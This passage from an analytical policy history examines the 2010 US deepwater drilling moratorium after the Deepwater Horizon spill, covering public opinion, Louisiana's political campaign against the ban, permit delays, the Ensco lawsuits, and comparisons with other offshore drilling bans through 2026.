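A quarter of the people in that survey said the spill had changed their environmental views, as did 35% of those it had hurt most economically, according to the University of New Hampshire's *Gulf Coast Residents Say BP Oil Spill Changed Their Environmental Views*. People who reported a change were also more supportive of the moratorium, so the spill did win the ban some supporters on the coast. But this was one survey, and it relied on people's own accounts of how their views had changed. Bishop, who followed people over time, found no such effect of living near the oil.

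The national shift against drilling was large but mostly temporary. Gallup's *Americans Divided on Increased Coastal Oil Drilling* cites Fox News polls in which support for more offshore drilling fell from 70% in early April to 60% in early May, and by June it was 44%. Pew Research Center surveys showed a similar fall, from 63% in February to 44% after the spill, according to the Center for American Progress. About a year after the spill, support had risen back to 57%, recovering two-thirds of the loss, according to Pew's *Offshore Drilling Support One Year after Gulf Oil Spill*.

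Opinion changed even faster in Florida, where support for more drilling dropped from 66% to 42% in about six weeks, according to HuffPost's *Support For Offshore Drilling Plummets In Florida*. By August, Public Policy Polling (2010) found 48% of Floridians for drilling and 44% against, though this was a different pollster asking a different question. If Salazar had wanted to keep the ban for years, he probably could not have counted on public opinion staying as it was in June 2010.

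### The campaign in Louisiana

Bobby Jindal, Louisiana's Republican governor, wrote to Obama and Salazar on 2 June, five days after the first ban, asking them to reconsider it. The state then backed the companies in the Hornbeck lawsuit. Jindal argued that federal officials could put more inspectors on the rigs instead of stopping work. His popularity gave them a reason to listen, as 65% of the state's voters approved of his response to the spill in June and only 32% approved of Obama's.

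The largest protest was the Rally for Economic Survival in Lafayette on 21 July. The Los Angeles Times' *Louisianans rally against oil drilling moratorium* described a nearly full Cajundome, which seats up to 13,000. Lieutenant Governor Scott Angelle, a Democrat at the time, led the crowd in a cheer of "Lift the ban!"

The Louisiana Oil and Gas Association, an industry lobby group, organised the event. Some employers closed for it and encouraged their workers to go, and the first 3,000 people were promised a free T-shirt, so the size of the crowd is a poor measure of public feeling. But the pollsters, who chose people at random that month, still found a majority of Gulf residents against the ban, so the industry was amplifying a real grievance.

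Trade groups also tried to show that the rest of the country agreed with them. On 15 July the American Petroleum Institute, the oil industry's main lobby group, repeated Bloomberg's mistake by promoting its 73% figure as opposition to the ban, in a post by Van Ryan, *Poll* (2010). The Offshore Marine Service Association, which represents the owners of supply vessels, did the same a day later, according to Marine Link's *OMSA on Drilling Moratorium Poll* (2010).

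The ban's most persistent opponent in Washington was Mary Landrieu, a Democrat who chaired the Senate's small business committee. In July she told the presidential commission on the spill that the ban had created "a second economic disaster" that could become greater than the first, according to *Moratorium, Jobs, and Oil Revenue*, published by IADC, an association of drilling contractors. Her committee held three hearings on the ban. The administration sent no witnesses to the first two, although a Commerce Department official attended the second, in Lafayette, and took notes.

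Landrieu and her Republican colleague from Louisiana, David Vitter, were the only senators present at the third hearing, on 16 September. They made much the same case, according to the record published by the Senate Committee on Small Business and Entrepreneurship. Vitter called the ban "Draconian". Landrieu argued that it spared the big oil companies and hurt restaurants, hotels and corner shops. Like Judge Feldman, she compared drilling with mining, pointing out that the government had not closed the country's other coal mines when an explosion killed 29 miners in West Virginia that April.

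The two parties disagreed about the ban nationally, but they had little reason to disagree in Louisiana. The Los Angeles Times reported that one in four people in the state depended on the oil industry for their livelihood. That figure must include many indirect jobs, because the industry itself employed far fewer people. Public Policy Polling put the industry at 16% of the state's economy, compared with 6% for fishing and tourism combined.

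Fishing and oil also shared workers. In the CBS News and New York Times poll, about three in ten people in the coastal counties said someone in their household worked in one of the two industries. Cherri Foytlin said many fishermen went back to the oilfields when their season ended. The ban could therefore cost a family its oil income after the spill had already stopped its fishing. Only 12% of Louisiana voters opposed offshore drilling, so politicians of either party had few votes to gain by defending the ban.

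Louisiana's Democrats had some influence that its Republicans lacked. On 30 July the House of Representatives, which Democrats controlled, passed an oil-spill bill with an amendment by Charlie Melancon, a Louisiana Democrat who was running for Vitter's seat. The amendment would have let companies resume drilling once they met the new safety requirements. The Senate never voted on the bill.

Landrieu went further on 23 September by placing a hold on Jack Lew, Obama's nominee for budget director. A hold is a senator's notice that she will object to a vote, which can delay it for weeks because the Senate usually schedules votes by unanimous agreement. Landrieu said she would keep the hold until the administration lifted the ban or eased it substantially. She kept it even after Salazar lifted the ban, because she wanted to see permits issued. She released it on 18 November, and the Senate confirmed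 Lew the same day.

### People who wanted the ban to stay

About a dozen local people stood outside the Lafayette rally with signs supporting wildlife and fisheries. One of them, the radio host Porsha Evans, had heard about safety shortcuts from relatives on the rigs, and she wanted a moratorium until someone established that all the rigs were safe. Wallace Senegal, a retiree, supported drilling but wanted the ban to continue until the rigs were safe. They were far fewer than the people inside, but the polls suggest that they spoke for a substantial minority, since around four in ten Gulf residents did not oppose the ban even in July.

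Environmental groups defended the moratorium in court, and some members of Congress wanted more than a pause. In May the six senators from California, Oregon and Washington had introduced a bill to permanently ban drilling off the Pacific coast. Much of the public also supported limits on drilling. In a mid-June poll by Pew and the National Journal, 35% of Americans wanted to allow existing offshore drilling but ban new drilling, and another 22% wanted to ban all of it.

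These supporters were spread across the country, and few of them stood to lose anything if Salazar lifted the ban. Its opponents were concentrated in a few states and had wages, businesses and house payments at stake. Polls count supporters and opponents equally, but people with that much to lose are more likely to attend a rally, lobby a senator or sue. This helps explain why most of the organised pressure came from opponents even though a national majority supported the ban.

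### Whether pressure moved the October decision

When Salazar lifted the second ban on 12 October, the Associated Press reported that the administration was "under heavy pressure from the oil industry and others" (Daly, 2010, *Obama Administration Lifts Deepwater Drilling Ban*). It also reported that a judge was still considering a challenge to the ban and that Democrats faced criticism for overextending the government's role in the economy. Greenpeace accused the administration of acting for electoral reasons. The table lists the political events alongside the work on safety.

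| Date in 2010 | Pressure and politics | Safety work and official decisions |
|---|---|---|
| 2 June | Jindal asks Obama and Salazar to reconsider | |
| 22 June | Judge Feldman blocks the first ban | |
| 12 July | | Salazar issues the second ban |
| 15 July | | BP caps the well |
| 21 July | Lafayette rally | |
| 30 July | The House passes Melancon's amendment | |
| 16 September | Landrieu's third hearing | |
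| 19 September | | Officials declare the well dead |
| 23 September | Landrieu places her hold on Lew | |
| 30 September | | The Interior Department announces new drilling rules |
| 1 October | | Bromwich recommends lifting the ban |
| 12 October | | Salazar lifts the ban |
| 2 November | Midterm elections | |
| 18 November | Landrieu releases her hold | |
| 30 November | | Original end date of the second ban |

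Pressure to lift the moratorium was strong from the start, but the moratorium stayed in place for four months. Salazar answered the injunction with a new ban and made no concession after the Lafayette rally or the House vote. Something else must have changed by October, and the obvious candidates are the sealing of the well, the new rules and the approaching election.

The safety work largely followed the timetable in Salazar's July memorandum, which he wrote before the rally, the hearings and Landrieu's hold. The main departure was Bromwich's early report. If Bromwich had used all his time, Salazar would almost certainly have decided after the election. The early report is the best evidence that politics affected the timing, but Bromwich had finished his public forums in mid-September and had little reason to wait once the new rules were out.

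Salazar gave only safety reasons for the timing. He said it was now appropriate to lift the ban for companies that could "clear the higher bar that we have set" (Hoch 2010, *Ban Lifted on Deep Water Oil Drilling*). But he also said "we are open for business", which sounds like an answer to critics in the industry, though neither remark is enough to establish his motives.

He had a weaker electoral motive than the dates suggest. The country was evenly split in August, and 64% of Democrats opposed lifting the ban, so ending it early risked annoying his own party's voters. Ending it early also could not put rigs back to work before polling day, because Bromwich expected the first permits to take "at least a couple of weeks". Any benefit would have been limited to a few Democrats in oil states. McClatchy's headline that day was that the decision "Could Boost Some Democrats". Melancon, the most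 obvious of them, lost to Vitter by a wide margin, though his loss does not rule out an attempt to help him.

Landrieu's hold is also a doubtful cause. She placed it only eight days before Bromwich recommended ending the ban, when he must already have been well into his work. The Senate then left to campaign until mid-November, so it could not have confirmed Lew in October even without her hold. Salazar may still have hoped that lifting the ban would get Lew confirmed when the senators returned, though it did not have that effect immediately.

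Salazar's decisions also roughly matched national opinion. He kept the ban while a majority supported it and lifted it after support had fallen below a majority. But the polls cannot show whether he paid attention to them, and the end of the leak would have changed both public opinion and his assessment of the risk.

Pressure alone was not enough to end the moratorium, since it failed all summer while the well was unsealed and the rules were unwritten. It is unclear whether Salazar would have acted as early without pressure, because he was still under pressure when the safety work was finished. Pressure shortened the ban by at most the seven weeks between 12 October and 30 November, unless he would otherwise have extended it.

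## Permit and rig counts: how long drilling really stopped

Companies still needed permits after Salazar lifted the second ban, and the wait kept most deepwater drilling stopped much longer than the six months he had announced in May.

### Counting the days

The table gives the length of the stop for each possible end point, counting from the first ban on 28 May 2010.

| End point | Date | Days |
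|---|---|---|
| Injunction against the first ban | 22 June 2010 | 25 |
| Salazar lifts the second ban | 12 October 2010 | 137 |
| Planned end of both bans | 30 November 2010 | 186 |
| First permit for a well the ban had stopped (Noble Energy) | 28 February 2011 | 276 |
| First permit for entirely new exploration (Chevron) | 24 March 2011 | 300 |
| First permit under a newly approved exploration plan (Shell) | 30 March 2011 | 306 |

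BOEMRE announced Noble's permit the same day, but the company did not expect to resume drilling until late March. It had drilled to 13,585 feet before the ban and was aiming for about 19,000 (Noble Energy, 2011). Companies that wanted to start new wells had been waiting longer, because Salazar had stopped issuing permits for them on 6 May, 322 days before Chevron's permit.

The regulator did approve three new deepwater wells between September and December 2010, but all three were for work that the bans had allowed.

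### What the permit records show

The best record is the regulator's monthly count of approved applications for permits to drill (APDs), *APDs Approved by Month as of December 31, 2010* (2011), which covers only new wells. For the first half of 2011, the figures below are the running totals in BOEMRE's *Status of Drilling Permits Subject to Enhanced Safety and Environmental Requirements* minus the 2010 approvals.

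| Period | New deepwater wells | Per month | New shallow-water wells | Per month |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2009 | 76 | 6.3 | 95 | 7.9 |
| January–April 2010 | 28 | 7.0 | 44 | 11.0 |
| May–September 2010 | 2 | 0.4 | 9 | 1.8 |
| October–December 2010 | 2 | 0.7 | 19 | 6.3 |
| January–29 June 2011 | 7 | 1.2 | About 34 | 5.7 |

Shallow-water permits fell steeply in the summer of 2010, although neither ban covered shallow water. They recovered to roughly 80% of their 2009 rate by the end of the year, while deepwater permits barely recovered.

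Critics of the slowdown cited a 71% fall in deepwater permits from an average of 5.9 a month before the spill. The baseline is correct, since the regulator approved 71 new deepwater wells from May 2009 to April 2010. From the lifting of the ban in October to 29 June 2011, it approved nine, or about 1.1 a month, a fall of 82%. In the four months after Noble's permit, it approved at most seven, a fall of about 70%. The critics' figure is therefore fair for the spring of 2011 but understates the fall over the whole period since October.

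Both sides chose convenient baselines for shallow water. Daly's (2010) *Ban lifted; uncertainties still face Gulf* reports that Governor Jindal compared the 12 permits issued since early June with a normal rate of 10 to 14 a month. That was about the rate in early 2010, but the average for the year before the spill was 7.5 a month. In May 2011 Bromwich told senators that permits were coming at "not a significantly slower pace" than in the past. The Center for Public Integrity's *Permitting some fudging on oil stats* pointed out that his comparison was with 2009, when the recession had cut demand for permits. An industry group answered with an average of 18 a month for 2005 to 2009, a period that included an oil price boom.

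Bromwich also told the senators that his agency had approved 14 deepwater permits since mid-February. Landrieu made him admit that 13 of them were for wells already under way when the Deepwater Horizon exploded. Total permit counts can also mislead, because one well may need several permits as its design changes. By late June the regulator had approved 57 permits that required proof of containment equipment, for only 17 wells.

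### Why permits did not follow the lifting

Companies had to meet new requirements, and the regulator had to learn how to check compliance. The Government Accountability Office, Congress's auditor, described this work in *Oil and Gas Management* (2012).

The drilling safety rule, which took effect on 14 October 2010, required outside engineers to certify the well's casing and confirm that the blowout preventer could cut the drill pipe. Companies also had to submit detailed diagrams of the preventer. During the spill, BP had repeatedly tried to activate one part of its preventer but had unknowingly activated another because of a misconnected hydraulic hose. The regulator's engineers, who at first had no experience of this work, printed each diagram, hung it on a wall and traced every line. They found errors, and some companies took up to six months to send a corrected diagram.

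Environmental reviews added to the delay. Until August 2010, the regulator relied on categorical exclusions, which exempt a whole class of projects from individual assessment. It then began to require an assessment for each new or revised deepwater exploration or development plan. One official told GAO that this change had lengthened plan reviews more than any other. Companies also had to calculate how much oil a well could spill in the worst case, a requirement that officials said confused both companies and the regulator for about six months.

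Bromwich also blamed a shortage of money. In a speech two days after Noble's permit, he said the agency's budget had stagnated for 20 years while deepwater drilling expanded (Bromwich 2011, *Remarks of Michael R. Bromwich*). He had an obvious interest in that explanation, but GAO also found problems with hiring, training and computer systems. Staff sometimes could not tell which version of a company's plan was the latest.

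GAO found that the median review time for a new deepwater well permit was 20 days before the spill, 68 days between October 2010 and May 2011, and 32 days from June to September 2011. The 68-day figure is based on only two permits, because GAO counted only applications that companies submitted and the regulator approved within the same period. That method leaves out the slowest cases, such as applications from October 2010 that were still undecided the following May, so the true delay was probably longer than 68 days.

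Deepwater permits stopped while shallow-water permits did not. The most important difference was that most deepwater companies had to prove they could contain a blowout on the seabed. The new safety rule and the agency's understaffing do not fully explain the gap, because both also affected shallow wells.

### The containment system

Salazar's October memorandum made access to containment equipment a condition of drilling, but the regulator told companies what evidence it would examine only on 8 November, nearly four weeks after he lifted the ban. A company then had to show that it could obtain and deploy the equipment for its particular well. In a February 2011 speech quoted in the American Petroleum Institute's *Industry Meets Final Requirement for Drilling to Resume* (2011), Bromwich called this "the principal issue" delaying deepwater permits.

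The main piece of equipment is a capping stack, an assembly of valves that a ship lowers onto a leaking well. The valves can shut the well or, if the resulting pressure might damage it, direct the oil through pipes to ships on the surface. Nobody had such equipment ready when BP's well blew out.

On 21 July 2010, six days after BP capped its well, ExxonMobil, Chevron, Shell and ConocoPhillips committed to building a shared well containment system. In December they set up a company to run it, and they had an interim version ready on 17 February 2011, according to the Marine Well Containment Company's timeline (2011). The regulator's staff visited twice to inspect the capping stack and watch tests.

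The interim containment system could work in 8,000 feet of water and process 60,000 barrels of liquid a day, according to Dittrick (2011), in *MWCC tests interim deepwater containment system*. BP's well was in shallower water, and scientists estimated its flow at 62,000 barrels a day at first and 53,000 just before BP capped it.

Noble received its permit 11 days later, but it had arranged to use a rival system. Twenty smaller oil companies had formed a group to use equipment from Helix (Helix Energy Solutions, 2011), and the regulator checked that the Helix stack suited Noble's well. According to Marine News (2011), four permits from late February into March relied on the Helix system, while Chevron used the larger companies' stack for its new exploratory well.

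The permit records support Bromwich's claim that containment was the main obstacle. By 29 June 2011 the regulator had approved 41 deepwater permits that did not require seabed containment, such as those for water-injection wells, and only one was pending. Among permits that did require it, 26 were pending and the regulator had sent 23 back for more information, mostly about containment. But a lack of equipment cannot explain why new wells were still scarce in the spring, after two containment systems were available. Environmental assessments and corrections to applications probably mattered more by then.

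### Ensco v. Salazar

The rig company Ensco sued over the bans in July 2010. After Salazar lifted the second ban, Ensco changed its case to challenge the permit slowdown. It did not apply for permits itself, but the oil companies that had hired its rigs were paying it reduced rates while the rigs sat idle. The oil company ATP later joined the suit.

In *Ensco Offshore Co. v. Salazar* (2011), Judge Feldman of the US District Court for the Eastern District of Louisiana ordered the regulator on 17 February 2011 to decide five permit applications within 30 days. The Administrative Procedure Act lets a judge compel a decision that an agency has "unreasonably delayed". Both sides agreed that before the spill, permits had taken about two weeks. The five applications had waited between four and nine months, and at least four months even excluding the time the bans were in force.

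The government's lawyers replied that the agency was short of resources, that it had returned four of the five applications for corrections, and that the offshore drilling act sets no deadline for permits. Feldman applied the 30 days that the act allows for reviewing an exploration plan. This was the weakest part of his ruling, because Congress had set a deadline for plans but none for permits in the very next subsection, so it may have meant to leave the timing of permits to the regulator. But he had a good answer to the worry that Ensco's customers would jump the queue. He saw no sign that anyone was working through the applications, and he described them as "an untended pile" rather than a queue.

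The order required the regulator to decide on the five permits but not to approve them, so it could have complied by refusing them all. In mid-March, days before the regulator had to decide, an appeals court suspended the order, according to JURIST's *Fifth Circuit gives government more time to decide on offshore drilling permits* (2011).

Feldman ruled for the companies again on 10 May, after a fuller review, in *Ensco Offshore Co. v. Salazar* (2011). He found that the regulator had unlawfully delayed nine applications, three of which it had since approved, and gave it 30 days to decide the other six. He wrote in the opinion that permits had begun to appear "plainly because of this lawsuit".

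The dates make it doubtful that the court order led to Noble's permit. The February order covered three applications by the oil company Nexen and two by another, Cobalt, and the regulator had approved none of them by May. It approved Noble's first permit before Feldman extended the order to three more applications on 1 March. The approval also followed the completion of the containment systems, which explains it at least as well. The lawsuit may still have encouraged officials to hurry, since Noble planned to use an Ensco rig.

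The history of one Nexen application suggests that companies and the regulator shared the blame for the delays. In the 210 days between the lifting of the ban and Feldman's May ruling, the regulator had the application for about 72 days and Nexen had it for about 138, while it was supposed to be making corrections. Nexen may have been waiting for containment equipment or clear instructions. Cobalt had a stronger complaint. It said officials had reported no faults in its applications and had told Cobalt it would go to the back of the queue because Ensco had sent a rig to French Guiana. The government disputed this and said it had returned applications with instructions.

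Ensco and the government settled before the 30 days were up. The government promised to decide the six applications within 30 days, and Feldman withdrew his injunction but left in place his finding that the delays had been unlawful. In his June opinion in *Ensco Offshore Co. v. Salazar* (2011), he recalled that he had also held some of the department's new safety requirements unlawful because it had imposed them without notifying the public and letting it comment.

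Three environmental groups appealed because they feared a general 30-day limit. In *Ensco Offshore Company v. Salazar* (2012), the US Court of Appeals for the Fifth Circuit dismissed their appeal, explaining that the limit applied only to the six applications. The companies had won decisions on particular wells but no binding deadline for future applications.

### Pressure to speed up permits

Opponents of the ban went on to campaign against the slowdown that followed it. In December 2010 Scott Angelle, the Louisiana official who had led the cheers at the Lafayette rally, founded the Back to Work Coalition. Its 12 members included the American Petroleum Institute and the US Chamber of Commerce. The coalition wanted clearer rules, faster approval of plans and more staff for the backlog, and by the end of February it had met Bromwich six times in five weeks.

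On 3 January 2011 the regulator told 13 companies that they could resume work on 16 halted wells without submitting revised plans for a new environmental review. They still had to meet the safety and containment requirements, so no drilling restarted immediately. This concession helps explain why nearly all the early permits went to old wells.

Republicans on the House Natural Resources Committee called the slowdown a "de facto drilling moratorium" in *Federal Court Orders Obama Administration to Act on Stalled Deepwater Drilling Permits* (2011). In May 2011 the House, which Republicans now controlled, passed the Putting the Gulf of Mexico Back to Work Act. The bill would have given the regulator 30 days, with extensions, to decide on a permit application, and treated the application as approved if there was no decision within 60 days. The House also passed bills to speed up sales of drilling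 rights and open new areas to drilling. The Democratic-controlled Senate did not pass any of these bills.

### When permits, rigs and oil recovered

Offshore's *GoM E&P activity sees slow, steady resurgence* (2012) reported that Greater New Orleans Inc., a business group that tracked permits, counted three deepwater approvals a month from November 2011 to January 2012, about half the pre-spill rate. But in March 2012, the Oil & Gas Journal's *US deepwater permits nearing issuance pace before Macondo oil spill* (2012) reported that approvals over the previous 12 months were only slightly below the pre-spill rate. These figures are hard to reconcile unless the second includes permits to bypass an obstruction or steer an existing well towards a new target.

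In September 2012, the regulator approved seven deepwater permits, one more than the monthly average before the spill, according to *Pace of deepwater permits continues to rise* (Beaubouef, 2012). Permitting had taken nearly two years to recover after the government lifted the ban.

Rigs left the Gulf gradually. Government economists counted four departures in their September 2010 estimate, and at least ten rigs had gone overseas by the following summer, according to Buchanan's *Offshore Vessel Operators Suffer As Gulf Oil Output Sags* (2011). If all ten were deepwater rigs, the Gulf had lost more than a fifth of the 46 it had before the ban. It is unclear how many returned, but other rigs could replace them. BP, for example, had five active rigs in the Gulf in 2012, the same number as before the spill, according to The Week's *The return of deepwater drilling*.

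Rig counts differ mainly because some include rigs doing maintenance or finishing wells. An average of 27 rigs were drilling in the Gulf in May 2010 and 18 in May 2012, according to a Southern Methodist University report summarised in Peripatetic Engineer's *State of the Gulf* (2012). The Week counted 40 active rigs in 2012, probably including those doing maintenance or finishing wells. Drilling had therefore not fully recovered two years after the first ban, although permits nearly had.

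Oil output fell later than drilling. Deepwater production reached a record in 2010, the year of both bans. Output from the whole Gulf then fell from 1.55 million barrels a day in 2010 to 1.32 million in 2011, and didn't pass its 2010 level until 2016. The ban cannot account for all of that. Government economists had expected it to delay production of 30 million barrels in 2011, or about 82,000 a day, roughly a third of that year's fall. The permit slowdown must have added to the loss, but output from old wells also declines naturally, and companies were finding cheaper opportunities in onshore shale.

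### Compliance time or a ban by other means

On the day Salazar lifted the second ban, Todd Hornbeck, whose company had led the lawsuit against the first, predicted a "de facto moratorium." He was right that companies would not drill soon, since the first permit came almost 20 weeks later.

The case for deliberate obstruction rests mainly on how the regulator handled applications. It published its containment criteria only after the ban ended, and it kept one of Cobalt's applications for 86 days before sending it back. Feldman suspected that officials were delaying on purpose and called the few early approvals "at best a tactical ploy". But he did not cite an order or email in which officials told staff to hold permits back. His rulings did not require one, because a delay can be unlawful without being deliberate.

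The need for time to comply explains more of the evidence than a deliberate effort to prolong the ban. Shallow-water permits took about four months to recover after new rules arrived in June. Deepwater permits, which had to meet an extra requirement, took a little longer to restart after October. Officials approved the exempt kinds of deepwater work, and they approved Noble's well within days of the containment systems becoming available. They would have had little reason to do either if they had wanted to keep the ban going by other means.

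Still, the two explanations differ less than they seem to. Salazar decided in October that promises of containment equipment were enough to lift the ban, but his regulator would not issue most deepwater permits until the equipment existed. Whether or not anyone intended it, the main safety condition remained in force after the ban ended and kept the rigs idle.

The early lifting, Salazar's most visible concession, may have produced little or no extra drilling. Even if the ban had run until 30 November, the oil companies would still have had to wait until February for containment equipment. Ending it seven weeks early let them apply sooner, and Noble applied three days after the lifting, but the regulator would probably have had time to review Noble's application anyway.

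## Comparison with other drilling bans: what explains the early end

By 12 October 2010, officials had declared BP's well dead and issued new drilling rules, an election was three weeks away, and the oil industry had been complaining for months. Because these overlapped, the history of this ban alone is not enough to tell which of them caused its early end. Comparing it with other drilling bans helps somewhat, since a few ended within months and others have lasted for decades. Two theories of politics may explain the difference.

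### Who organises, and how long the public pays attention

The economist Mancur Olson argued in *The Logic of Collective Action* (1965) that a few people who each stand to lose a lot usually organise better than a large public whose members each gain a little. Suppose a ban costs an industry $1 billion, and a campaign to end it costs $1 million. A company that bears 1% of the loss loses $10 million, so it would gain by paying for the whole campaign if the chance of success were better than one in ten. If the ban is also worth $1 billion to the public, spread evenly over 100 million households, each household gains $10, and few will write a letter to defend the ban for that amount.

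In *After Disaster* (1997), the political scientist Thomas Birkland used the term "focusing event" for a sudden, rare and harmful event that officials and the public learn about at the same time. Such an event gives an opening to groups that already wanted change. The Exxon Valdez spill of 1989, for example, broke a long deadlock in Congress over liability for oil spills, and the Oil Pollution Act followed in 1990. But groups that have not won their measure before attention fades may have to wait for the next disaster.

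Together, the theories imply that a government can stop an industry just after a disaster but will find it hard to keep it stopped, because crews and boat owners lose money every week while most other people stop paying attention. They predict that bans on work already under way will be short, and that bans in waters where nobody drills will last, since the people who might one day work there don't know who they are and so are unlikely to organise against the ban. The nearby coast may also have hotels and fishing fleets, whose owners have reasons to organise in support of it.

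### Santa Barbara, 1969

On 28 January 1969 a well blew out beneath a Union Oil platform in the Santa Barbara Channel, off southern California. Nothing like it had happened off an American coast before, though Macondo later released about 50 times as much oil, by Aldy's figures. In early February the Interior Secretary, Walter Hickel, stopped drilling and production on federal leases in the channel. He began letting companies resume work that spring, although oil was still seeping from the seabed. Sun Oil installed a new platform in the channel in November.

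The department tried a longer halt in 1971, when it suspended 35 leases in the channel and asked Congress to cancel them. Oil companies sued, and a federal appeals court held in *Gulf Oil v. Morton* (1973) that the department could suspend the leases while Congress considered the request, but not after Congress adjourned without acting. Two years later, in *Union Oil v. Morton*, the same court treated an open-ended suspension as a taking of the company's property that the offshore drilling act did not authorise.

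After the spill, California stopped offering new leases in the first three miles of sea, which the state controls. It has kept to that policy for more than 50 years and made it law in 1994. Hickel was responding to the same spill on the same coast, but he stopped companies from using leases they had already paid for, while California refused to grant new ones.

The old federal leases are still in dispute. In June 2026 environmental groups amended a lawsuit over the restart of production from a platform in the channel, according to the Harvard Environmental and Energy Law Program's *Regulatory Tracker*.

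### Congress's bans on new leases, 1982 to 2008

Starting in 1982, Congress used its yearly budget laws to bar the Interior Department from spending money on leasing in certain waters. The bans eventually covered the Atlantic and Pacific coasts and parts of Alaska and the Gulf (Hagerty 2011, *Outer Continental Shelf Moratoria on Oil and Gas Development*, a report for Congress). In 1990 President George H. W. Bush added his own ban, using a power to withdraw unleased seabed from sale, and President Bill Clinton later extended it to 2012.

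Birkland's theory does not explain the start of these bans well, since Congress passed the first one 13 years after the Santa Barbara spill. Their survival is more impressive than that of a permanent law, because supporters had to win renewal every year, which they did for about 27 years.

The end of the bans does not fit Olson's theory neatly either. Oil passed $140 a barrel in the summer of 2008, and President George W. Bush lifted most of the presidential ban that July. Congress let its ban lapse on 30 September, during a banking crisis. Hagerty links the change to the economic turmoil and to claims that the United States was falling behind countries that allowed more offshore drilling. The industry had wanted the bans lifted for years, but they ended when fuel prices were hurting nearly everyone, so the large, scattered public may have mattered more than the organised industry.

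Yet the bans' expiry opened very little offshore area to new leasing. The government has held no lease sales in the Atlantic since 1983 or in the Pacific since 1984, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Five-Year Offshore Oil and Gas Leasing Program* (2025). Governors on both coasts have generally opposed new sales.

### The eastern Gulf and the decision of December 2010

In 2006 Congress banned leasing in most of the eastern Gulf until 30 June 2022. Florida's tourism and fishing businesses wanted the ban, and the armed forces use the area for testing and training from Eglin Air Force Base. No company has produced oil there commercially. The ban was under pressure before the Deepwater Horizon exploded. Aldy notes that in 2009 a Senate committee approved a bipartisan bill that would have opened the area. In its March 2010 plan, the Obama administration also considered opening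 part of it.

Salazar dropped that idea on 1 December 2010, seven weeks after he lifted the deepwater ban. He announced that the 2012–2017 leasing programme would leave out the mid- and south Atlantic, along with the part of the eastern Gulf that Congress had closed.

This is the most useful comparison available because the same secretary made both decisions after the same spill. Differences between presidents, or in how shocking the disaster was, therefore cannot explain why he reopened the waters where companies had rigs and crews but closed those where they had neither.

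However, the contrast does not show that lobbying was the cause. Even without lobbying, Salazar would have known that idling 33 wells cost more than leaving seabed unleased, and an official who simply weighed costs against risks might have made the same two decisions. The December closure also gave up little, because Congress had already closed the eastern Gulf until 2022 and nobody had bought an Atlantic lease for 27 years.

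It has still lasted. The Obama administration proposed an Atlantic sale in 2015 and dropped it the next year. President Donald Trump's first administration proposed several in 2018. But in September 2020, eight weeks before a presidential election, Trump withdrew the eastern Gulf and the Atlantic waters off Florida, Georgia and South Carolina from leasing until June 2032. He soon added the waters off North Carolina.

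### Where the closures stand in late 2026

The closures now face their most serious challenge in years. In November 2025 the Interior Department proposed 34 lease sales over five years, none of them off the Atlantic coast, according to the Bureau of Ocean Energy Management's *Notice of Availability of the 11th National Outer Continental Shelf* (2025). Six of the sales would be off California, starting in 2027. Two, in 2029 and 2030, would be in a new area made from part of the eastern Gulf, with a 100-mile buffer off Florida, as *Offshore* reported.

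| Measure | What it stopped | Oil work there? | How long it lasted | Position in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Santa Barbara suspension, 1969 | Drilling and production on federal leases | Yes | Months, for the first leases to reopen | Some producing leases remain |
| Congress's yearly bans, 1982 | New leases on most coasts | Little | About 27 years | Expired, but no Atlantic or Pacific sale since; six sales proposed off California |
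| Eastern Gulf ban, 2006 | New leases off Florida | No production | 20 years so far | In force until June 2032; two sales proposed |
| Deepwater bans, 2010 | Drilling on 33 wells, and new ones | Yes | 137 days, including the gap | Over |
| December 2010 decision | New leases in the Atlantic and the closed part of the eastern Gulf | No production | Planned to run to 2017 | No sale in either area since |

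The eastern Gulf sales cannot go ahead unless someone changes Trump's 2020 withdrawal, which the department still follows in other sales. A 2025 law requires 30 Gulf sales by 2040, and the first excluded the withdrawn blocks, according to the Bureau of Ocean Energy Management's *BOEM Advances First Two OBBBA Offshore Lease Sales*.

Supporters and opponents of the drilling plan are now organising. Guith (2026), in *The South-Central Gulf*, an article for the US Chamber of Commerce, cites an estimate commissioned by two oil industry groups that drilling in the new area would support 133,000 jobs by 2040. Among the opponents, Florida's two Republican senators introduced a bill on 2 October, presented as a way to protect military readiness in the Gulf. Bradbury (2026), in *Council gives support of opposition to expand offshore oil and gas drilling*, reports that 54 state and local officials signed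 a letter asking the administration to remove Florida's Gulf coast from the plan.

The 133,000 jobs are a good example of a benefit that, under Olson's theory, is hard to turn into votes. Guith writes that a project takes five to seven years or longer to go from lease sale to first oil, so nobody can yet say which welder or cook would get one of those jobs, while a hotel owner in Pensacola already knows what is at stake. WorkBoat's *Florida Republicans push back on Trump administration offshore lease plan* reports that the administration had meant to have the programme in place by October but had not finished it as of early November.

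One recent closure seems to contradict the prediction. In January 2025, President Joe Biden indefinitely withdrew offshore areas from leasing, including the whole Atlantic coast and the eastern Gulf, where there was almost no industry to object. Donald Trump rescinded the withdrawals two weeks later, on his first day in office.

The courts have not settled whether a president can reopen seabed that an earlier president closed to drilling. In 2019 a federal court in Alaska held that a president may close unleased seabed but not reopen it. An appeals court later vacated that ruling because Biden had made the dispute moot. In October 2025 a court in Louisiana held that Biden had exceeded his authority because he had meant his closures to bind later presidents indefinitely. A new challenge to Trump's reversal was pending in Alaska in January 2026, according to the Congressional Research Service's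 *The Scope of Offshore Energy Withdrawals* (2026).

Biden's order was short-lived, but the Atlantic stayed closed because Trump's Interior Department proposed no lease sales there. Whether anyone can drill is therefore a better measure than how long each order remained in force. By that measure, the prediction holds for the Atlantic but is in some doubt for California and the eastern Gulf.

The government has also undone one of the main reforms that followed the spill. In 2011 the Interior Department split the offshore regulator in two, so that the officials who sold leases no longer supervised safety. The Trump administration has since merged the two agencies into the Marine Minerals Administration, according to MarineLink's *81m Acres Opened in Gulf of America Lease Sale* (2026). Birkland's theory would predict this kind of slow reversal, though it took 15 years.

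### Britain and Norway in 2010

Neither of the two big North Sea producers stopped drilling already under way. Britain doubled its environmental inspections of rigs in June 2010 and let Chevron drill a new deepwater well west of Shetland that autumn. It also opposed stricter controls the European Commission was planning. More than half of the European Union's offshore rigs were in British waters, according to *After a Pause for Breath, Let's Drill Baby…* (Rowell, 2010), published on the website of the campaign group Oil Change International.

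Norway made a distinction much like the one in the theory. Its oil minister, Terje Riis-Johansen, announced in June that he would allow no drilling under new deepwater licences until he knew more about the accident, but companies could keep drilling under the licences they already held.

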